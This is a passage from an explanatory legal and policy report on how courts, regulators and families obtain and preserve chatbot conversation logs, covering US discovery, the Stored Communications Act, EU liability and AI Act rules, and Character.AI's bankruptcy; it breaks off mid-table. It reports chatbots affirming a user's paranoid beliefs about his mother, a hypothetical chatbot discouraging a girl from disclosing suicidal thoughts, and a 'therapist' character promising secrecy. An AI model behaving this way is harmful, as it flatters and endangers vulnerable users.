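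A temporary chat doesn't appear in the user's history or add to the chatbot's memory. Once the user closes it, they have nothing to export, although the provider may hold a copy for a few days or weeks. Even a large disclosure of logs can miss these chats. In a copyright case, a judge ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of its logs, but the sample excluded temporary and deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill.

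### When the user has died

Adam's father found the ChatGPT conversations on his son's phone, so the family could read them before deciding to sue. OpenAI, which had its own copy, told the court that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused the death, Bloomberg Law reported.

Other families have only part of the record. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had made some of his ChatGPT conversations public. In them, the chatbot agreed that his printer was a surveillance device and that his mother was monitoring him, according to Fortune (2025). They contain no specific discussion of killing her or himself, but the full log could show whether he ever raised either with the chatbot.

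According to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025), Suzanne Adams's estate alleges that OpenAI refused to hand over the chat log. The estate says the company cited a separate confidentiality agreement, according to an aggregator's summary, Particle's *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*. According to the same summary, Ars Technica found no clear OpenAI policy on what happens to a user's data after death. Even if the estate's allegation is true, it doesn't mean that OpenAI could withhold the log if a court ordered its disclosure.

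Soelberg's estate is suing OpenAI separately in federal court, in the *Lyons* case, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. An estate can often exercise the dead person's rights over an account, so Soelberg's estate has a better claim to ask for the log outside court than the estate of his mother, whom he killed.

The police can get a chat log without suing anybody. Under its policy for government requests, OpenAI discloses user data in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety (OpenAI, 2026). The policy excludes requests from users and from people involved in civil lawsuits. Detectives may therefore read the conversation months before relatives can.

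In Britain, a coroner investigating a child's death can ask Ofcom to obtain information from an online service that the child used. This helps only if the Online Safety Act covers the service, and the Act does not yet cover every chatbot.

### When the chatbot spoke about somebody else

The easiest way for the accountant to get the record is to ask the baker, who can export the conversation and hand it over. The baker has no obvious reason to refuse, except that she may be embarrassed to have believed the chatbot or may want to keep private other things she told it that day. If she refuses, the accountant can sue the provider and then ask the court to order the baker to produce her copy.

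An accountant in Europe could also try data protection law. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, and a false claim that a named person was convicted of a crime is personal data. The provider could answer that it can't reliably find one accountant in billions of conversations, or that disclosure would violate the baker's privacy. The second objection is weaker if the provider can supply the false statement without identifying the baker. But the accountant has to know which provider to ask, and the GDPR does not protect the data of people who have died.

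### Discovery

American plaintiffs can demand far more in discovery than any provider offers its users. But they have to file a lawsuit first, and under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) a federal complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. Suzanne Adams's estate could quote the conversations that Soelberg had published, but a family that suspects a chatbot was involved and can't unlock the phone might have no conversations to quote. Texas allows people to question a potential defendant under oath before suing, with a judge's permission, but the federal courts have no equally broad procedure.

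Once a case is under way, the federal rules let each side obtain information that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. A court judges proportionality by considering what is at stake, which side has access to the information, what each side can afford, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. In a suit over a user's death, the user's chat log easily passes this test because it is central to the case, the provider can copy it cheaply, and the family may have no other source.

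A request for other people's conversations is harder to justify. A family might want them as evidence that the chatbot had encouraged other suicidal users, but those users have not sued anyone and may not want strangers reading what they wrote. Courts can reduce the intrusion by ordering only a sample, requiring names to be removed and issuing a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that a judge in the copyright litigation against OpenAI upheld an order to produce 20 million anonymised logs. OpenAI had wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

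Discovery also covers messages between employees. In the same litigation, a judge ordered OpenAI to produce Slack messages and emails about its training data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). The judge also rejected most of OpenAI's claims that the messages were confidential legal advice. A bereaved family could use discovery to ask what staff knew about failing safeguards.

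Companies have to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a provider deletes a chat after 30 days under its normal policy and nobody has complained, it has probably done nothing wrong. A family that suspects a chatbot played a part in the harm should therefore write to the provider at once, identify the account and ask it to keep the log, the safety data and the model. The letter doesn't have to prove anything, but it makes later deletion much harder to excuse.

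If a party loses electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable care of it, and nothing can replace that evidence, a federal judge can order whatever is needed to repair any harm to the other side. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence before telling jurors to assume the evidence was unfavourable or deciding the whole case against that party. These rules also bind plaintiffs, so a user who plans to sue shouldn't delete embarrassing chats.

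### Does the Stored Communications Act cover chatbots?

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to protect email and other data that people leave with computer companies. It bars companies that offer the public an electronic communication service from disclosing the contents of stored messages unless an exception applies, such as the sender's or recipient's consent. A similar ban applies to companies that store or process data for their customers. The police can obtain contents with a warrant, but the Act has no exception for civil subpoenas, so courts have generally refused to make email and social media companies give users' messages to private litigants.

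If the Act covers chatbots, the accountant would be worse off than a user or a user's estate. Users can consent to the disclosure of their own conversations, but the accountant can't consent for the baker. A court could still order the baker to produce her own copy, because the Act restricts the provider and not its customers. The accountant's larger loss would be the chance to use a subpoena, as Volokh suggests, to find other people who received the same accusation. The Act lets a provider tell a private litigant who its customers are, but identifying those who saw the false conviction would reveal something about what they read.

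There is a good argument that the Act does not apply to chatbot conversations. An email company carries a message from one person to another, while a chatbot's user writes to the provider's own system. The provider then looks like the recipient, and a recipient can consent to disclosure. In addition, the ban on disclosing customers' stored data applies only when the company holds the data solely to provide storage or processing and has no authority to look at the contents for other purposes. Most providers train their models on consumer chats by default, which is arguably another purpose. In *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), a California appeals court used similar reasoning to hold that the Act did not protect content that Snap and Meta could use for their own business. The state's supreme court agreed to review that decision.

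The personal website veda.ng, by contrast, treats chat logs and saved memories as protected contents. Someone who types a secret into a chatbot probably expects about as much confidentiality as they would with email, and "computer processing" fairly describes what a chatbot does with the words. The case for coverage is stronger for users who have turned off training on their chats and for business customers whose contracts forbid it.

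The answer also affects what executors can get. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that the Act allowed Yahoo to give a dead man's emails to his personal representatives if they consented on his behalf, but the court did not order Yahoo to do so. Most states have since adopted a model law on digital assets that lets an executor obtain the contents of a dead person's communications only if that person agreed, for example in a will or through an online tool. According to veda.ng, ChatGPT has no such tool.

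But the model law defines those contents by the kinds of service that the Stored Communications Act covers. If the Act doesn't cover chatbots, a chat log may count as an ordinary digital asset, which the provider must normally disclose to an executor who needs it to settle the estate. A narrow reading of the Act could therefore help a family if the person who died left no will.

### The ruling on the Tumbler Ridge logs

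Plaintiffs who obtain a log in discovery often can't show it to anyone outside the case. If the court also seals it, journalists and other injured people can't learn from it. Federal courts presume that the public may read court records. According to *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), from a copyright case against Anthropic in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, a party needs "compelling reasons" to seal a filing that is more than tangentially related to the merits of a case, and only "good cause" to seal other filings.

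On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, of the same court, ruled on whether the public could read the ChatGPT logs of the 18-year-old who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. Survivors, families and the British Columbia government are suing OpenAI for negligence. The plaintiffs had already seen enough of the logs to propose redactions. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) sets out the arguments.

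OpenAI wanted all the logs sealed. It pointed to the police investigation in Canada, but the police had not asked for secrecy. It also invoked British Columbia's privacy law. Corley called the reference vague and noted that in more than a month nobody from the province had asserted a privacy interest, while the provincial government opposed sealing. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. She called a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already reported many of the conversations, including in two *Mother Jones* articles that autumn.

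Corley allowed narrow redactions for "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives or other weapons, and gave the parties 14 days to propose how to file those passages under seal. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. The shooter had told ChatGPT that she was a minor with mental health problems. In Corley's view, a central issue in the cases was how the chatbot responded to such a user, including to requests for violent sexual fantasies. She ordered that the rest be released on 8 December.

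The ruling is a strong precedent for openness in similar cases, but the facts here were unusually favourable to disclosure. The user was dead, much of the material was already public, and the government that might have defended her privacy wanted the logs released. A living user who objected to publishing conversations about an illness would have a much better argument. Corley's finding on the Stored Communications Act is also limited, because another company could present the argument more fully and other judges don't have to follow her.

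A Georgia court had already unsealed the record in *Walters*, the defamation case, at the request of a legal clinic at New York University. Neither Walters nor OpenAI opposed the request. Judge Cason granted it in the *Walters Unsealing Order* (Superior Court of Gwinnett County, 2025) because nobody had shown that harm to anyone's privacy clearly outweighed the public interest.

### The new European rules

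Courts in most EU countries give litigants less access to an opponent's files than American courts do. The new Product Liability Directive narrows the difference for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, so courts may have to decide whether a major update turns an existing chatbot into a new product.

The directive counts software as a product, so European claimants don't have to argue over whether a chatbot is one, as American claimants do. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover damage to a reputation or lost income on its own, so the accountant could not use it. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product. A provider will probably argue that a wrong answer is information, and a claimant will reply that the defect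 is in the software that produced it.

Suppose a father in Lyon sues over his daughter's death. He has screenshots of one evening's conversation, in which a chatbot discouraged her from telling anyone about her suicidal thoughts. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. The screenshots might be enough to get the rest of the log, the safety scores and the hidden instructions. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets and other people's interests. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which would help the father if he received thousands of pages of raw data.

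If the provider doesn't comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the chatbot was defective. The court also presumes causation if the harm is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Otherwise, the father would have to show that the defect caused his daughter's death. The provider can try to rebut either presumption. American judges can also treat a fact as proven against a party that disobeys a disclosure order, but they can choose a milder penalty.

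Article 9 covers only evidence that the company still has. If the provider deleted the log on schedule before anyone complained, it hasn't withheld anything. The father could then turn to another part of Article 10, which helps claimants who still face excessive difficulty proving their case, especially because of technical complexity, after the defendant has disclosed what it has. He would need to show that a defect, or its link to the death, was at least likely, which would be difficult with only one evening's screenshots.

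### Why a transcript may not be enough

A complete transcript proves what the chatbot wrote, and a defamation claimant may need nothing more on that point. A family that challenges a chatbot's design also has to explain why the chatbot wrote those words. The cause might be the model, the provider's hidden instructions, or a memory from a conversation weeks earlier, and the user's screen may not show any of these. In a very long conversation, the system may also have dropped or shortened the early messages before the model produced its last reply. The family's lawyers should therefore ask for everything the model received, along with the exact model version and its settings.

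An expert can use that material, but not a transcript alone, to test whether a different design would have prevented the harm. The expert could run the same conversation with stricter instructions, or without the stored memories, and compare the replies.

Even an accurate re-creation of the conversation may not reproduce the original answer, because a model's replies vary by chance. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain question 1% of the time. If each attempt is independent, an expert who asks the question 100 times has about a 37% chance of never seeing the dangerous answer. After 300 attempts, the chance is still about 5%. A provider therefore can't disprove a user's account by asking the question a few times and getting safe replies.

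Outsiders can't repeat the test once a provider retires the model. Suzanne Adams's estate blames GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in February 2026, two months after the estate sued. A provider can still run a retired model if it has kept the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A preservation order could impose a similar duty for a particular lawsuit, though the provider might also need to keep the software around the model. The provider would no doubt object to the cost.

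The provider doesn't have some of the evidence about causation either. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), OpenAI asked the California court in September to send the Tumbler Ridge cases to Canada. It argued that the police officers, mental health providers and school officials who could explain the attack are in British Columbia, out of reach of a California subpoena. The argument suits OpenAI, but it has merit, because the log contains the shooter's own account of her life and a court will also want to hear from people who knew her.

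### When the provider goes bankrupt

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its assets up for sale. The assets included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the chats came with users' profiles, their IP addresses, and the risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged. Some users had discussed self-harm and eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists or physicians.

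The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. They quoted the statement in the company's privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", and complained that the buyer would not have to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) recounts that one of the company's "therapist" characters had gone further than the policy, telling testers that anything they shared "stays just between you and me".

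A company's promise of privacy doesn't automatically stop the sale of its users' data in bankruptcy. Gotberg (2025) testified to the US Senate that users who were promised privacy and creditors who were promised payment have claims of equal priority, although selling the data helps the creditors at the users' expense. The judge weighs the two claims, often with advice from a consumer privacy ombudsman. In the 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe, the ombudsman recommended asking customers to opt in, but the court approved the sale anyway, according to a case summary by Midpage. But 23andMe's privacy statement had warned customers that their data might be transferred in a sale, and the buyer agreed to keep that policy.

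The states had less success in getting such terms into Character.AI's contract. A draft from early November contained none of the nine conditions they had set for a buyer, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The version signed on 16 November by Smirks and Pangs, a company formed three days earlier, included promises from Character.AI about user consent and age checks, but these promises expired when the sale closed. It also called for a court order that would move the chats without anyone's further consent and free the buyer from liability for "any user interactions" before the sale, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). Someone harmed by a character before the sale could then find that the buyer held the log while Character.AI, which was bankrupt, owed the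 compensation.

The bankruptcy court had ordered the appointment of an ombudsman at the states' urging. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the ombudsman and the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog dropped their objections to the bidder after Character.AI disclosed that the investment firm Octave Advisors was backing it.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denied it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said chat histories would move with the platform so that users could keep their accounts, and that the new owner was committed to its privacy standards. The sale still needed court approval, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

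Jones wants the court to examine the models as well as the chats, because a model can retain personal information from the conversations it was trained on after its owner deletes them. He cites earlier cases in which the FTC made companies destroy algorithms built with improperly obtained data. Destroying a model would be a serious remedy for a privacy violation, but it would also eliminate the system that an injured user's expert might need to test. A court could avoid this by having an independent custodian keep a sealed copy of the model until related lawsuits end.

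The sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. This keeps children's conversations from the buyer, but they may be the best evidence of what the characters did to those children. Jones points out that nobody has publicly established whether Sewell Setzer's chats are still in the company's dataset. Character.AI didn't say in its announcement what will happen to the excluded accounts after the sale. A family that has not yet sued would be wise to export whatever it can and ask the bankruptcy court to have the rest preserved before what is left of the company shuts down.

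## What must companies record, keep and report?

The main AI laws in the United States and the European Union do not require providers of general-purpose chatbots to keep the text of users' conversations. The EU will require event logs for some AI systems from December 2027, and several laws already require reports about certain kinds of harm. These reports can alert a regulator, but they may not preserve the words that an injured person would need in court.

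Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner. It wrongly says yes, and she is hospitalized with internal bleeding. An event log might record that a certain version of the model answered her at 14:02 and that no safety filter was triggered. The stored text would show her question and the wrong answer. An incident report to the authorities would describe the bleeding. A company can produce any one of these records without the other two. A *logging mandate*, a legal duty to record certain events or conversations and keep them for a set time, may therefore not require the company to keep the text.

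### Event logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and monitor how the system works. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't specify whether the log must include what a user typed.

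Article 19 of the Act, reproduced in a guide by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their work, such as an employer that screens applicants with AI. Someone chatting at home is not a deployer.

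Most general chatbots fall outside these rules because the Act does not class them as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as certain medical devices, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, marking exams or credit scoring. The list doesn't include companionship or everyday health questions. Fraser and colleagues note that the Act treats companion chatbots as low-risk and requires little of them beyond basic transparency.

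A system's classification as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, advertising and terms. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as intended if the provider presents its system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude them. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing suggested otherwise. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this effectively creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk.

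That reading could bring the largest chatbots under Article 12, but the guidelines are a draft and would not bind a court. A provider could also stop advertising its chatbot to recruiters and exclude recruitment uses everywhere. Even a chatbot that counted as high-risk would need only the traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", so logs designed to trace hiring decisions might do little to help the woman with the blood thinner.

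In July 2026, the EU postponed the logging rules, which were due to start that August. Under the amending regulation (EUR-Lex), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a use listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of a regulated product. Systems already on the market by the date that applies to them are exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers update chatbots so often that the exemption may not last long, though they will probably dispute which updates are significant.

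### Incident reports in the EU

Article 72 also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale by collecting and analysing data on how they perform throughout their life. The article doesn't specify a method, and the Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance with a template.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The deadline is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers normally report to the national authority where the incident happened. If one company makes both the model and the chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it reports to the Commission's AI Office instead under the 2026 amendments.

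The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines "serious incident" broadly for injuries. The term covers hospital treatment and serious psychological illness, even when AI causes them indirectly, such as when an AI error leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Violations of fundamental rights count only if they are significant and on a large scale, so a company would not have to report the false claim about the accountant.

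Article 73 also bars providers from investigating by altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes, unless they tell the authorities first. The draft guidance gives modifying log files as an example.

Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't start until the end of 2027. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, treats the reporting duty as starting with those rules. That seems the better reading, because until then a provider can't use the legal classification to tell whether the duty covers its system.

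For ordinary chatbots, the more important rule is *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, in force since 2 August 2025. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful ones, including those behind the best-known chatbots. Whether or not the chatbot itself is high-risk, the model's provider must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal on the Commission's template.

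A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets out the details. Signatories agree to report a death within 10 days and other serious harm to health within 15, and to describe, as far as they can, the outputs that led to the harm. They also agree to keep the documentation for at least five years. The dangerous part of a conversation might therefore remain in an incident file long after the provider has deleted the chat.

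But an injured person may never see that file. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that reports under Articles 55 and 73 go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine or publish them. The AI Office must publish its decisions against companies, but it can use information it collects in an investigation only for the purposes of the Act.

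These duties also depend on the company finding out about the harm. The woman with the blood thinner may thank the chatbot and close the app before she starts bleeding. Her doctors may not ask where she got the advice. Unless she or someone else complains, the provider has only a record of a friendly conversation and doesn't know there is any harm to report.

### What American laws require

The table compares two Californian laws with New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

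| | Who is covered | What they report | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California) | Operators of companion chatbots | Yearly number of referrals to crisis services, and procedures for suicidal users, from July 2027 | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Data from the reports, and each company's procedures |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the most powerful models | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised yearly summary |
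| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers of the most powerful models | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | A yearly report from that office |

None of these laws requires a company to keep ordinary conversations, and SB 243 prohibits identifying users in the yearly reports. SB 243 lets injured people sue for violations, but they would have to obtain a record of the conversation some other way.

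SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. That definition could describe ChatGPT as well as Replika, but the law exempts customer service bots, some productivity tools, many video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, warns that these exemptions may cover mainstream providers.

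The yearly figure also measures the wrong thing, because it counts how often a chatbot referred someone to a crisis service and leaves out the times it failed to notice a suicidal user. In a case like *Raine*, where OpenAI points to ChatGPT's many suggestions to seek help, a company could count each formal crisis referral under SB 243 without reporting the death.

Comparing companies would be difficult too. If one reports 50,000 referrals and another 5,000, the first may have more distressed users, a more sensitive detector or more customers. As Mengesha and colleagues explain, a raw count of incidents depends on how dangerous a system is, how many people use it and how readily people report harm. The reports would be more useful if they also included the number of users and the results of tests for missed cases.

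SB 53 and the RAISE Act target catastrophes. SB 53, the California law, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Some security breaches and losses of control over a model also count. One user's suicide would not qualify, and the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, where eight people died, probably wouldn't either. But SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, which could help a plaintiff show what a company had promised to do.

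New York's separate law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts but does not require a yearly report. Fraser and colleagues compare the law with SB 243, an Australian code and OpenAI's own policies. They rate Australia's accountability rules as very strong. They think OpenAI's policies lead the field on unhealthy attachment to chatbots but are light on accountability and transparency.

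### The chatbot laws of 2026

Legislators in 34 American states proposed around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 had become law by the end of July, according to JCOTS. Many of the proposals follow SB 243. They typically require reminders that the chatbot isn't human, a procedure for users in crisis and yearly reports on safety measures and incidents. The state's attorney general usually enforces them. JCOTS expects enforcement to be difficult, because attorneys general are understaffed and most of these laws don't assign a technical agency to clarify vague terms or audit companies.

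Two Virginia bills, which legislators sent to JCOTS for study instead of passing, would have gone further. One would have required companies to tell the attorney general within 15 days about any death, suicide attempt, severe injury or psychiatric emergency that they knew was linked to their chatbot. The other would have required them to publish an anonymised catalogue of incidents. Together they would have covered deaths, which a count of referrals leaves out. The first bill, like the EU's rules, covered only harm that the company knew about.

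China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally, and the final rules followed in 2026. The draft required providers with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users to assess their service's safety and send the assessment to the provincial regulator, not to the public. It also let users delete their chat history and required providers to get users' separate consent before training models on their conversations. An older Chinese law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, but those are technical records, and the law doesn't define them as copies of what people wrote.

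### When a court orders a company to keep everything

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete the conversation afterwards. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang issued a *preservation order*, which forbids deleting material that may be evidence. OpenAI had to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even those that users had asked it to delete. The order covered most consumer accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise.

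OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises and that the news organisations were only guessing about what the deleted chats contained. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. A ChatGPT user also asked to join the case, calling the order mass surveillance. Wang denied his request, reasoning that she had only ordered a private company to keep its own data for one lawsuit.

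The duty ended on 26 September 2025, except for certain accounts that the news organisations had identified, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved. For the previous four and a half months, deleting a conversation had removed it from the user's screen but not from OpenAI's servers. If a teenager deleted a conversation in June 2025 and died in July, the company might therefore still have it. The family would need a court's permission to use material saved for a copyright case.

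The later order to hand over 20 million logs was more intrusive in one respect, because the other side's lawyers and experts would read them. OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. Wang replied that conversations without any newspaper text could still matter to OpenAI's fair use defence, which depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for.

Wang relied on the removal of identifying details and a protective order to protect users' privacy. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that in December she refused to reconsider because OpenAI had not shown that its users were at risk despite these safeguards. Stein agreed in January 2026. He added that ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, unlike people whose phone calls the government secretly records.

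Stein's comparison is fair but incomplete, because someone who deletes a chat has also made a choice about it. Removing names offers limited protection, since a user who describes her job, her town and her divorce may still be easy to recognise. The sample didn't include deleted chats, so the months of forced retention added nothing to it.

### Why Europe is unlikely to require blanket chat logs

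An EU law that forced every provider to do what OpenAI did in the summer of 2025 would probably not survive in court. In 2006 the EU adopted a directive that made phone and internet companies keep data on all their customers for six months to two years. The data showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they had said. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the directive.

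The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim. It objected that the directive covered practically everyone, including people with no connection to any crime, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access. The court also held that the directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact because it didn't apply to the content of communications, whereas a chat logging mandate would apply largely to content.

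The court later held in *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) that national laws can't require general and indiscriminate retention of such data to fight crime, though they can require companies to keep data on particular people or places. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed general retention for a limited time when a country faces a serious threat to national security. It also allowed authorities to order companies to quickly preserve data they already had. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the court rejected a German law that required general retention, even though companies had to keep most of the data for only ten weeks.

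Russia required messaging services such as Telegram to store the content of all users' messages for six months and make it available to the security services. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, found that this violated the right to private life.

A supporter of chat logging could argue that these cases are different. The governments wanted the data for police and security services, whereas access to chat logs could be limited to injured people and safety regulators. Several of the rulings are also based on a directive about electronic communications, which may not cover messages a person sends to a company's own computer system. And many providers already keep saved chats until the user deletes them, so a mandate would mainly require them to keep deleted and temporary chats as well.

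That last point weakens the case for the mandate, because those are the conversations users most clearly wanted deleted. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would apply even if the communications directive didn't. A judge would ask why companies must store millions of harmless conversations about illness, sex and debt to preserve the few that might matter in court. The AI Act's six-month rule is safer from such a challenge, since it covers events in a limited class of systems and data protection law overrides it.

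### Five ways to preserve the evidence

Lawmakers have options besides requiring providers to keep everything or letting them choose what to keep. The table compares five designs by the claims they would support. "Third person" means someone, like the accountant, whom the chatbot described to another user.

| | False claim about a third person | Injury or death of a user | Same wrong answer to many users | Who or what is exposed |
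|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Yes | Yes | Yes | Every user, including those who delete chats |
| Keep flagged chats | Rarely | Often, if the danger was visible | Only for dangers the filter looks for | People in distress, and people flagged by mistake |
| Keep technical data only | No | Only alongside a transcript | In part | When and how often people use the chatbot |
| Give users a verifiable copy | If the user cooperates | If someone can open the copy | Only if many users come forward | Anyone whose device or account falls into the wrong hands |
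| Preserve on notice | If the notice arrives in time | If the notice arrives in time | Only what still exists at that point | The few users whom a notice concerns |

Keeping every conversation is the only design that would reliably help an accountant who hears about one a year later, because the provider could find the baker's chat and any others containing the same accusation. But the provider would have to keep the conversations for at least as long as people have to sue. During that time, a hacker, a police force or the buyer of the company if it went bankrupt could get hold of them all.

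Companies would store much less data if they kept only flagged chats, which Anthropic's policy already allowed it to keep. This would suit cases like *Raine*, where the company's systems had allegedly detected the danger. It would do little about confident mistakes, because a filter wouldn't flag a polite answer about ibuprofen or an accountant. It would also give a company that fears lawsuits a reason to flag fewer conversations, so a regulator would need to set the threshold for flagging or test the filter.

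Technical data could include the versions of the model and its hidden instructions, the settings, which memories the system used and the scores from safety filters. These records can't show what the chatbot wrote without the text. But if a family has the transcript from a phone, their expert could use the records to find out which system to test and whether the company's filters detected the danger. Technical data can also be sensitive, because a high self-harm score reveals something about a person's health even without the text.

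A verifiable copy would let the user keep the evidence, so the provider wouldn't need to store the conversation. When a conversation ends, the provider would turn the whole text into a short code called a hash. Changing even one letter of the text produces a different code. The provider would then sign the code with a secret key and send the user the conversation and the signature. Years later, anyone could use the provider's matching public key to check that the provider signed exactly this text.

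If the baker had such a copy, the accountant could prove what the chatbot had told her without relying on the provider's records. The file should also contain the technical data, perhaps encrypted so that only a court-appointed expert could read the hidden instructions. A signature can't stop people from losing the file or showing only the conversations that help them. It also makes a chat harder for the user to deny. A violent husband who finds the file on his wife's phone would know it was authentic, and a prosecutor could use it against the user.

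Preserving on notice resembles what American companies must already do when they expect a lawsuit. The EU's AI Office can now order the companies it supervises to keep the data it needs to check that they follow the Act. A law could give injured people and families a similar right. A company that received a credible notice would have to preserve the conversation, the safety scores and the model version for, say, a year. Nobody outside the company would see the material until a court allowed it. This design is also the closest to the quick preservation that the Court of Justice accepted in *La Quadrature du Net*.

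Its weakness is timing, because a deleted chat may be gone within weeks, while a grieving family may take months to find out that a chatbot was involved. A third person, such as the accountant, also can't say whose conversation to freeze, so the provider would have to search other people's chats for the accountant's name.

The last three designs work best together. Technical data kept for a year or two, a signed copy for the user and a right to freeze whatever remains would give most users and their families enough evidence to sue, without a central store of everybody's conversations. These measures would help the accountant much less, because he would still depend on the baker having kept her copy and mentioning what she had read. Keeping everything would solve this, but it is hard to justify storing the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people for claims like the accountant's.

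## Who can see that many users are being harmed in the same way?

Only the provider has all users' conversations, so it is best placed to see that its chatbot is harming many of them in the same way. But it usually finds only the kinds of harm it looks for, and it decides what to tell the public. Other people see parts of the problem and seldom have a way to combine what they know.

Suppose a chatbot tells 3,000 people in one month that they can safely take ibuprofen with a blood thinner, and 40 of them go to different hospitals with internal bleeding. Each doctor sees one patient who took the wrong painkiller. The table shows who might notice a pattern like this, and what they would probably miss.

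| | What they can see | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
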